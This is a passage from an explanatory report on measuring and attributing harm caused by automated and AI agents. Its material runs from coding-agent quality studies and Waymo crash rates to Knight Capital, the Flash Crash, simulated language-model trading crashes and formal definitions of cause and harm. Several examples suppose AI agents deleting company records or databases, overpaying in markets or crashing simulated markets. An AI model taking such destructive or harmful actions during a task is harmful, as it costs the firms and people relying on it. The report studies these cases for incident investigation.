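Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents bring lasting quality problems whether or not a project already used AI. The evidence supports this for complexity, but for warnings in projects that already had AI editors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -5% to +49%, which is compatible with a large increase or none.

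The parallel trends assumption is also doubtful in places. In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the agent's first pull request, which the agent cannot have caused. Perhaps some projects adopt an agent when they are already starting a major expansion. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge isolated differences of this kind and call them concerning. They also infer the adoption dates from branch names, account names and signatures. A developer who submits an agent's code under a personal account leaves no such trace, so some of the comparison projects may have been using agents, which would make the measured effect too small.

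Other studies found partly similar results. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used a similar design for the AI code editor Cursor. Its users wrote significantly more code only in the first two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) counted design flaws in how the parts of Java projects fit together. The number of flaws barely changed after the projects adopted agents (+1.1%, well within chance), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Flaws per line fell by 6.7% because the projects had more code, so the drop is not evidence that the agents improved the design.

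An average effect can also hide large differences between users. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects in which an agent was the first AI tool. Complexity rose by 53% in projects with no written instructions for AI tools and by 27% in projects that had them. This difference does not establish that missing instructions, a background condition, account for half of the harm, because well-run projects are more likely to write instructions, and some may have written them only after the agent arrived. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance. The paper presents the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

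The choice of agent matters as well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and matched human contributors for 90 days. Project maintainers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex at half the human rate, and changes by Devin, another coding agent, at 1.3 times the human rate. Some of this gap could reflect the tasks, since developers may give different agents different kinds of work.

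### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison of its taxis with human drivers. It is a yardstick comparison, because the fleet never had human drivers and so has no earlier period to compare with. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
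|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | -95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | -82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | -82% |

Waymo's robotaxis had about three crashes with serious injury or death, while the same driving at human crash rates would have led to about 58. The figures count every such crash in which something touched the robotaxi, whoever was at fault.

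Comparing the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers is only informative if the two groups drive in similar conditions. When Waymo's fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) set out a method for matching them. It calculates human crash rates from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, then weights them by where in each city the robotaxis drive. The weighting matters because the human rate of injury crashes varies by location, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

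Some mismatches remain between the Waymo and human data. Waymo has to report every injury crash, whereas about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police. The company raises the human injury rate to allow for this, using a national estimate that may be wrong for particular cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

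A simpler mistake, which would matter more, is to compare a fleet operator's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing the fleet's rate with the 1.9 would understate human drivers' crash rate by over 40%.

The human benchmark, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, is the right baseline for judging whether robotaxis have made the streets safer. A careful driver is a better baseline for judging whether a robotaxi drove badly in a particular crash, but Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for careful drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

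Still, the difference is too large for these problems to explain easily. The human injury rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to account for Waymo's advantage. The Waymo comparison is therefore more convincing than the coding studies, despite its simpler design.

### From a group's errors to a single error

A rise in rents affects every tenant in a building, so an average overcharge of $25 is a reasonable first estimate for each of them. Errors are different because each one either would or would not have happened without the agent.

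Suppose that a group of firms adopts a purchasing agent and a group of similar firms does not. Each group made 100 costly errors in the previous year. In the next, supplies are disrupted everywhere, and errors rise to 160 at the adopters and 140 at the others. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the adopters would have made 140 errors without the agent, so the excess is 20. The attributable fraction is the share of harmful events in an exposed group that exceeds the number expected without the exposure:

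(160 - 140) / 160 = 12.5%

The agent's vendor could fairly reply that this excess might be due to chance. If errors occur independently, the standard error of the excess is roughly the square root of the sum of all four counts, or about 22, which is larger than the excess itself. If the groups were a hundred times larger, with 16,000 errors at the adopters and 14,000 at the others, the excess would be 2,000 and its standard error about 220, so chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The attributable fraction would still be 12.5%. More data can therefore provide strong evidence that the group was harmed, while an error chosen at random from the adopters' errors still has a seven in eight chance of being among those expected without the agent.

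The fractions in real studies are often similarly small. If an agent raises a project's warnings by 18%, the excess is about 15% of the new total. Maintainers undid Devin's changes at 1.3 times the rate for human changes, so the excess is about 23% of Devin's undone changes.

An investigator can learn more by sorting the errors by type. Suppose 24 of the adopters' 160 errors, but only four of the other firms' 140, involved confusing kilograms with pounds, and that each group had made four such errors the year before. Each group then made 136 errors of other types, so the whole excess comes from the unit errors, for which the attributable fraction is 20/24, or 83%. A firm that suffered a unit error therefore has good statistical evidence against the agent, while a firm that suffered another type of error, such as ordering from a bankrupt supplier, has none. The investigator should choose the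 types before looking at the counts, as with the dates in an event study.

### The "doubling of risk" argument

Courts have faced the same problem with drugs and toxic chemicals. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among others. The attributable fraction is 1 - 1/RR, which exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2. Since civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, some have reasoned that an exposure probably caused a person's illness only if it more than doubled the risk.

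The best-known American example is the Ninth Circuit's 1995 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families blamed their children's limb defects on Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. They added that a smaller increase might be enough when combined with other evidence about the particular child.

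In the purchasing example, the relative risk is 160/140, or 1.14. The adopters would have needed more than 280 errors to pass the test. A court that relied on the test alone would reject all 160 claims, although the agent caused at least 20 of the errors. If there were 300 errors, the court would accept every claim, including those for errors that would have happened anyway.

The argument also has a flaw that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained in the 1980s. An exposure that prevents some cases and causes others causes more cases than the excess, as with the cable makers' surplus copper. Suppose the purchasing agent prevents 80 errors that human buyers would have made and makes 100 that they would have avoided. The total is 140 - 80 + 100 = 160, as before. The excess is still 20, but the agent caused 100 of the 160 errors, or 62.5%. The court would still reject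 every claim, even though each is now more likely right than wrong.

Counting totals also misses harm that an exposure brings forward. Suppose an agent skips maintenance, and a pump that would have failed in November fails in March instead. The firm has one pump failure that year either way, so the excess is zero, but the firm lost eight months of use because of the agent's decision.

If the comparison is sound, the excess is therefore a minimum, so the agent caused at least 20 of the 160 errors and could have caused all of them. To conclude that it probably did not cause a particular error, one must also assume that it rarely prevents errors or makes them happen sooner. The probability of necessity is the chance that a given harm would not have happened without the exposure, and group totals can usually only set limits on it.

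That assumption is often reasonable for a poison, which mostly adds new illnesses to those people would have had anyway. It is much less reasonable for an AI agent that takes over someone's job, because the agent removes that person's typical mistakes and introduces its own. Waymo's robotaxis are an extreme case because they had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so there is no excess. They were still involved in about 180 injury crashes. A human driver might have avoided some of these, but identifying which ones would require reconstructing or simulating each crash.

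## Order records of trading algorithms

To explain a single loss rather than an average over many, an investigator needs a detailed record of what the automated system did. Financial markets have had such records for longer than most industries. Exchanges and brokers log each order and trade, with its time and the account or firm behind it. Investigators used these logs to study the Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's trading failure of 2012. The programs involved followed fixed rules and were much simpler than current AI agents, but they traded without anyone approving each step while the market itself was moving.

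### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges. SMARS failed on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

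In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter stopped the function from sending more orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

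When the market opened on August 1, the seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the old setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

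Attribution was easy because each customer's order stated how many shares to trade. Every trade beyond that number was one Knight would not otherwise have made, and the firm could list them all. The seven servers that worked correctly also provided a comparison, since they handled the same kind of order that morning without sending any excess.

The size of Knight's loss depended on both the listed trades and the prices at which it could close its positions. A general fall in the market would have added little to the loss. If both groups of stocks had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost $35 million on the shares it owned and gained $31.5 million on those it owed, a net loss of $3.5 million. Even a 10% fall would explain only $35 million of the $460 million loss.

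The prices of the individual stocks mattered much more, and Knight had moved many of them itself. In 75 stocks, its trades made up over 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, Knight did over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that pushes a price up while buying will usually lose money when it stops buying and has to sell. But a slower or luckier sale could have reduced the loss, so its size depended on later decisions and the market as well as the faulty server.

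Knight's staff also made the failure worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began to run Power Peg too. The missed server is still a but-for cause of the whole loss, but part of the loss also required the mistaken repair. An investigator could use the time of each order and the server that sent it to count the unwanted trades that came after the repair.

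Complete records did not help much during the emergency. The unwanted shares went into an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. A company that runs several AI agents could avoid mixing their positions by giving each agent its own account.

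Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). The violation was the lack of adequate safeguards, so the SEC did not have to determine how much of the loss came from the server, the repair or the market.

### The large seller in the Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account at length.

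At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, according to the joint report. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

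By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. By 3:08 they were almost back to their starting level. No news about American companies could easily explain both the fall and such a quick recovery, which suggests that the selling itself had pushed prices down.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had moved the price, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Its algorithm had worked as designed, so there was no list of unwanted trades like Knight's. The best baseline is probably a slower sale. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that took account of price and time, but in May 2010 it took about 20 minutes. This is good evidence that the firm could have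 sold more slowly, but it does not prove that a slower sale would have prevented the crash, because the market was calmer on the earlier day.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) added another cause when it accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the conditions that led to it. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead others about supply or demand. He later pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case (Hedgeweek, *Flash crash trader Sarao admits CFTC charges and pleads guilty*).

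In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Navinder Sarao admitted that his main program kept several large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost none traded. He also admitted that these orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash.

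| New York time | Event on May 6, 2010 |
|---|---|
| 12:17 p.m. | Sarao starts a continuous run of his main spoofing program |
| 2:32 p.m. | Waddell & Reed's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:40 p.m. | Sarao switches his program off |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The price kept falling after Sarao switched off the program, although he went on placing other spoof orders by hand until about 2:45. The consent order finds that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. It relies on the regulators' own preliminary report from 2010 to link that imbalance to the crash. Sarao's admission adds little evidence for this link because, although he knew what he had intended, he was no better placed than anyone else to know what the market would have done without him.

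The economist Eric Aldrich, the astronomer Greg Laughlin and a colleague at Stanford Law School concluded that Sarao was most likely not responsible for the crash (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). They found that sell orders did build up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one, according to a passage quoted in WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*. They thought the unsettled market and the way Waddell & Reed sold were enough to explain the crash.

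The two sides largely agree about what the records contain. The consent order also puts the orders from Sarao's program at least three or four price steps away from the best offer. They disagree about how other traders reacted to orders that far away. The consent order finds that many traders, including automated ones, look at the total number of orders on each side of the market. If so, distant orders could have deterred buyers.

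Sarao's program usually had little effect on prices. He activated it 3,653 times over several years, and while it was running the price fell by slightly more than one step on average, or roughly 0.03%. He is therefore unlikely to have been the sole cause of the crash. The average is weaker evidence about whether he made the crash worse, because the same orders could have had a larger effect on a day when buyers were already scarce. When he switched the program off, its orders were almost equal in size to all the buy orders in the market.

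### Did high-frequency traders make it worse?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. They classified more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour. The accounts they called High Frequency Traders were the 16 busiest of those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They then used a regression to relate the change in these traders' holdings each second to changes in the price over that second and the 20 before it.

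The relationship did not change significantly for high-frequency traders during the fall, but it did for slower intermediaries. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. This is reasonable evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the crash by suddenly changing how they traded.

Whether these traders worsened the crash depends on the baseline. Their behaviour was not unusual for them, because even on ordinary days they tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and to sell as prices fell. But the same habit could deepen a crash, and shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped further. They may have added to the fall compared with a dealer who had to keep buying.

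Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the regression because prices and holdings affect each other. A sale lowers the price, and a lower price prompts more sales, often within the same second. The fall also lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

The study's data also left out orders that never led to a trade. Sarao's main program placed and changed orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars that day, but only 81 of those contracts traded. The study therefore could not have detected his spoofing.

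Better records settled one dispute about what the large seller did. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists who studied the seller's own trades, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. But no order log can show what everyone else would have done if the seller had acted differently.

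In 2010, American regulators had no single record that followed an order across all the stock exchanges. In July 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It covers trades and changed or cancelled orders for shares and options, but not for futures such as the E-mini. Since 2018, European rules have required firms to identify the algorithm responsible for a trading decision. Investigators can now find out more quickly which program did what, although the records do not show why it did so.

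### An agent that moves its own benchmark

A large trade can distort the benchmark in an event study, just as news about Intel or Biogen can. On May 6, the E-mini fell, and the decline spread to shares across the country. If a share and the index both fell by 5%, the share's abnormal return would be about zero, and a large seller could truthfully say that everything had fallen.

The copper agent could cause the same difficulty if it bought in a small local market. Suppose copper costs $10,000 a tonne in the morning, and the agent buys 600 of the 1,000 tonnes sold that day, at an average of $10,300. Other buyers pay an average of $10,250 for the remaining 400 tonnes.

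| Benchmark | Price per tonne | Apparent overpayment on 600 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price that day | $10,280 | $12,000 |
| Price before the agent started | $10,000 | $180,000 |

Comparing the agent's price with the day's average price makes the agent look good because its own purchases account for most of that average. If the agent had bought everything sold that day, it would have matched the average exactly, however much it paid. Using the morning price instead avoids this problem but attributes to the agent any rise that would have happened anyway. The right benchmark is what the price would have been that day without the agent, which nobody observed.

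Deleting the agent's orders from the log and rematching the rest would not produce that price either, because some of the remaining orders were reactions to the agent. In the Flash Crash, for example, some traders bought E-mini contracts from the large seller and sold shares at the same time to profit from the price difference. Many of those share sales would not have happened without the large seller. To estimate the agent's effect, an investigator has to model how other traders would have behaved without the agent.

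Traders often use the rule of thumb that an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large would move the price twice as much. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) simulated a market in which the traders offering to buy and sell were adaptive software agents, and found that price effects departed from this rule. In some conditions the market absorbed an order, while in others the reactions to it set off a cascade. An expert who applies the usual rule to a market full of AI agents could therefore badly misjudge the damage.

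### Simulated markets with language-model traders

In a simulation, researchers can run the same market with and without an agent, and can give an asset a true value that trading does not alter. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) did this with agents built on language models, whose combined orders set the price. When the agents shared accurate information, they moved the price towards the true value faster. Models differed mainly in how strongly they traded when the price was wrong. Real markets have no such fixed benchmark, so an investigator could not easily tell whether an agent had distorted a price or corrected it.

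The results also depend on how easily the simulated price moves. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) put 15 language-model agents in a market with large standing orders to trade at 99.5 and 100. Every recorded price stayed within that range. According to the paper, these small movements do not measure the effect the agents would have in a market with fewer standing orders.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) studied a market in which the agents' sales moved the price. Most of its runs used a table of responses that the researchers had measured beforehand. In a further check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made each decision live during the ten minutes after a news headline, based on prices that its agents' earlier sales had changed. That check included the feedback between sales and prices that makes the Flash Crash hard to analyse.

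When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs and 600 did so in 97%. Removing 200 of the 600 agents would usually prevent a crash, but removing only one would hardly ever prevent one, so almost none of them is individually a but-for cause. If all 600 accounts use the same model, an investigator should ask what would have happened if the model had responded differently in every account, because examining one account at a time could clear them all.

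A crash also required more agents when the market was deeper, meaning that people were willing to trade more near the current price. Depth is a background condition, and it can determine whether the same decisions cause a crash or go unnoticed. By the paper's calculation, 1,500 agents would be about 1% of the agent-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison assumes that they all trade one stock on one model's decisions, which is unlikely on most days.

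A simulation of this kind can establish that a group of agents could crash a market. To use one as evidence about a particular loss, an investigator would also have to show that the simulated traders react to a large order as the real ones did. Researchers are beginning to test this directly. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for the price effects that emerge in models that generate artificial order books. For past events, the order records contain traders' real reactions, so an investigator can check a simulation against them before using it to estimate what the traders would have done under different conditions.

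## Formal definitions of cause and harm, and how to divide a loss

Almost all of the 600 agents that together crashed the simulated stock market would not count as causes of the crash if the but-for test were applied to one agent at a time. The test can fail in the same way with only two agents.

### Two agents and one deletion

Suppose a company has two AI agents, A and B, that can both delete its customer records. At 2:00 both send the delete command, and either command alone would have been enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Neither command is a but-for cause of the loss, because if either one had not been sent, the other would still have deleted the records.

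Now suppose that A deletes the records at 2:00, and B is due to delete them at 2:05. B starts on time, finds nothing to delete and stops. Although A deleted the records, its deletion is again not a but-for cause of their being gone that evening, because B would have deleted them anyway. This is pre-emption, in which one cause stops another from taking effect.

Computer scientists handle both cases with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that show how each one depends on the others. To work out what would have happened if one variable had been different, they replace its equation with a fixed value and recalculate the rest. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a modified version of the definition with three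 conditions:

- The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- The outcome would not have happened if the candidate had been different while certain other variables kept the values they actually had.
- The candidate has no unnecessary parts.

If no other variables have to keep their values, the middle condition is just the but-for test. The option to hold some of them fixed solves the pre-emption case:

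| | A deletes | B deletes | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Without A's deletion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Without A's deletion, holding B at "no" | No | No | No |

B did not delete anything, so the definition allows an investigator to hold that fact fixed. With it fixed, the records would have survived if A had not deleted them, so A's deletion is an actual cause. Taking B off the schedule makes no difference whichever variables the investigator holds fixed, so B is not a cause.

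When both agents send the command at once, holding B's command fixed does not show that A's command is a cause, because B's command would delete the records anyway. Only removing both commands saves the records, so the pair is the cause and each command is part of a cause. Likewise, in the 1928 rental car case, the missing brakes and the unpressed pedal are together the cause of the accident.

However, the definition identifies which agents contributed but not how much, so being part of a cause can mean very little. For example, if the market crash needs more than 400 of the 600 agents, every group of 200 is a cause and every agent is part of one.

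The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model has no variable for whether B deleted anything, and treats the records as lost whenever A acts or B is on the schedule, pre-emption becomes overdetermination, and B counts as part of the cause without having touched a record. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such choices, but argue that they cannot do so until someone has written the model down. For software, investigators can often settle the dispute with time-stamped logs.

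### Two definitions of harm

A caused the deletion, but B would have deleted the records five minutes later. Whether A did serious harm, or only the harm of losing the records five minutes sooner, depends on the definition of harm. Two research groups proposed formal definitions in 2022, both with automated systems in mind.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which is a baseline in the sense used so far:

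harm = max(0, value of the outcome under the default action − value of the actual outcome)

If the investigator is unsure what the default action would have led to, the harm is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given what did happen.

Their main financial example resembles the problem of a falling market. Alice invests $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, add a trade that earns a certain $10, or cancel the investment. The default is to leave the investment alone. Suppose the market falls and Alice would have lost $100 under the default. If the assistant multiplied her stake by 20, she loses $2,000 and the harm is $1,900. If it added the $10 trade, she loses $90 and the harm is zero.

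Richens and colleagues also calculated that an assistant that penalises risk never makes the $10 trade, although the trade always leaves Alice better off. It treats market swings as effects of its own actions, so it cuts or cancels her investment to avoid them. They found that an assistant that penalises harm picks either the trade or the 20-fold stake, depending on how much weight it gives to harm.

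Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves that person below the default level and, compared with some alternative, is an actual cause of the person getting that outcome rather than a better one. The default can vary with the setting, so a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. "Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome.

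A case from Beckers and colleagues shows the difference. A self-driving car carrying Bob detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in eight seconds. The car allows ten seconds for a driver to respond to an alert, so it does not alert Bob and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. He claims that he could have swerved around the stationary car if his car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues score no injury as 1, hitting the fence as 0.5 and the collision as 0.

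| Definition | What the investigator assumes | Result for steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | The default is to do nothing | No harm (a benefit of 0.5) |
| Default action | The default is to alert Bob, who swerves safely | Harm of 0.5 |
| Default level | The default is 1, and the only alternative is to do nothing | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Default level | The default is 1, and the car could have alerted Bob, who swerves safely | Strict harm |
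| Default level | The default is 0.5 | No harm |

The third result arises as it does in the deletion case. The car did not hit the obstacle, so the definition allows that fact to be held fixed, and Bob is then unhurt without the fence. The harm is not strict, because doing nothing would really have led to the collision. The manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence was justified, and Bob can argue that the list of alternatives was too short. Neither definition can be used to determine whether Bob would have swerved in time.

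Each group has published counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, a default action can never be harmful. If a doctor gives the standard drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the harm is zero when the standard drug is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that the natural comparison in this case is with no treatment. Investigators should watch for the same problem when a vendor argues that its agent merely followed instructions. If following instructions is the baseline, an agent that followed them cannot have caused any harm.

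Holding actual events fixed can lead us to attribute harm to a choice that made no difference to the outcome. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he does not, so the soldier dies either way. But the first sharpshooter did not fire. If we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Measuring harm against a default level can also miss real harm. If a thief takes Bob's money and a colleague replaces it, Bob ends up no worse off than the default, so the theft counts as harmless. An agent's deletion of files would also count as harmless if staff then restored them.

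Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by distinguishing total harm from direct harm, which excludes an action's effect on what others do. Compared with doing nothing, A's total harm is the loss of the records for five minutes, and its direct harm is their permanent loss. Beckers and colleagues object that this distinction lets the modeller choose the answer. The objection is fair, but both measures are useful. Total harm is the loss the company would have avoided by switching off A alone, and direct harm describes what A's command did.

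For an incident investigation, a default action is probably more practical. Investigators can look for evidence of what would have happened if the agent had stopped and asked, whereas a contract or a court usually determines the level of wellbeing that someone was entitled to expect. The actual-cause definition is slow to check when there are many variables, since it may require trying every combination of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to need only small models, but Richens and colleagues doubt this because even their own simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

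### The probability of necessity

Sometimes an investigator cannot establish whether a harm that followed an action would have happened anyway. The investigator may still be able to estimate the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the action.

Death rates or error rates alone do not normally determine how much harm a decision caused, as an example from Richens and colleagues shows. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 20% of patients die.

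Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so the probability of necessity is zero. The allergy to treatment 2 is unrelated to how well a patient resists the disease, so half of the patients it kills would have survived without treatment, and the probability of necessity is 50%. No comparison of death rates, however large, could reveal this difference. Calculating the probability of necessity requires a full causal model, which includes the equations and the probabilities of outside factors such as the allergy.

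Without such a model, group rates still limit the probability of necessity. If harm occurs at rate p1 with the agent and p0 without it, in groups that are otherwise alike, this probability is at least (p1 − p0)/p1, or 0 if that is negative, and at most (1 − p0)/p1, or 1 if that is greater than 1. The lower limit is the attributable fraction. The upper limit holds because the agent can cause harm only to those who would otherwise have escaped it.

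For the cable makers with surplus copper (30% of the agent's users and 20% of the other firms), the limits are one third and 1. The true value equals the lower limit if the agent never prevents a surplus. This assumption, called monotonicity, fails for treatment 2, which saves some patients and kills others.

The upper limit is uninformative for rare harms, but when a harm is common it can rule out a finding that the agent probably caused it. If 80% of users and 60% of other firms had overbought, the probability of necessity would lie between 25% and 50%. Even without assuming monotonicity, the agent would then be no more likely than not to have caused a typical user's surplus, though evidence about a particular firm could change that.

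### Shares that add up to the loss

The effects of two necessary causes can add up to more than the loss, as with the copper order and the price fall. Suppose an agent deletes a database whose backups are missing, and the loss is $100,000. With working backups, the deletion would have cost $10,000 in staff time. Without the deletion, the missing backups would have cost nothing. Preventing the deletion would therefore have saved $100,000, and having backups would have saved $90,000, for a total of $190,000.

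The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a loss into shares that add up to the total. It introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each cause the average of what it adds to the loss. This method would have split Household's disputed $5.67 evenly.

| Order | Added by the deletion | Added by the missing backups |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion first | $10,000 | $90,000 |
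| Missing backups first | $100,000 | $0 |
| Average | $55,000 | $45,000 |

A good argument for this rule is that it is the only one that always divides the whole loss, gives equal shares to causes that play identical roles, gives nothing to a factor that never makes a difference, and gives consistent results when several losses are added together. People who agree on these principles therefore have to divide the loss this way.

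But the shares are set by convention. An investigator can confirm the $100,000 from invoices and could support the estimate of $10,000 with backups by running a test. No observation could show that the deletion's share is $55,000 rather than $60,000, because the average gives equal weight to orders that describe no real sequence of events. Each row of the table also matches a reasonable view. An engineer who regards accidental deletions as a normal hazard, which backups exist to handle, would attribute only $10,000 to the deletion. A lawyer who takes the missing backups as given and corrects only the agent's conduct would attribute the full $100,000 to it.

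The shares also depend on how the investigator lists the causes. Suppose the backups were missing because the backup job had failed and someone had switched off the alarm that would have alerted staff. Repairing either fault would have provided working backups. Three causes can be arranged in six orders. The deletion adds $100,000 in the two orders where it comes last and $10,000 in the other four, for an average of $40,000. The failed job and the disabled alarm get $30,000 each. The deletion's share falls from $55,000 to $40,000, although the incident is the same.

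A company and a vendor can still agree in advance to divide losses this way. An incident report should give the underlying costs ($10,000 with backups, $100,000 without) so readers can apply a different rule.

### Sharing responsibility for a crash

*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among vehicles after a crash. At each time step, the method lets some vehicles take the safest available action while the others repeat what they actually did. It then calculates the chance that they still crash if all the vehicles behave as safely as possible for the remaining steps, and repeats this for every combination of vehicles. A vehicle's degree of responsibility is its average effect on the chance of a crash, divided by the total for all vehicles, so the scores add up to 1.

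They recreated three crashes from US government records in a driving simulator. In the first, a car that hit a stationary pedestrian scored 1, and a car driving alongside it scored 0. In the second, a car that joined a highway from a petrol station and hit a truck also scored 1. In the third, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, and each scored 0.5 because either could have avoided the crash by stopping. A third vehicle nearby scored 0. The calculations took between 2 and 90 seconds.

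These scores rest on a very coarse model. Each road consisted of at most 12 squares, and every vehicle moved or stopped exactly as intended. A real motorcycle needs distance to brake, so its rider might have been unable to avoid the U-turning car. The method also ignores right of way, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, and many people would blame the driver who made the U-turn. The pedestrian was not one of the agents, so the method could not assign the pedestrian a share. Such a score can separate an agent's decision from background conditions only if the calculation includes those conditions. Otherwise, it divides the whole loss among the agents.

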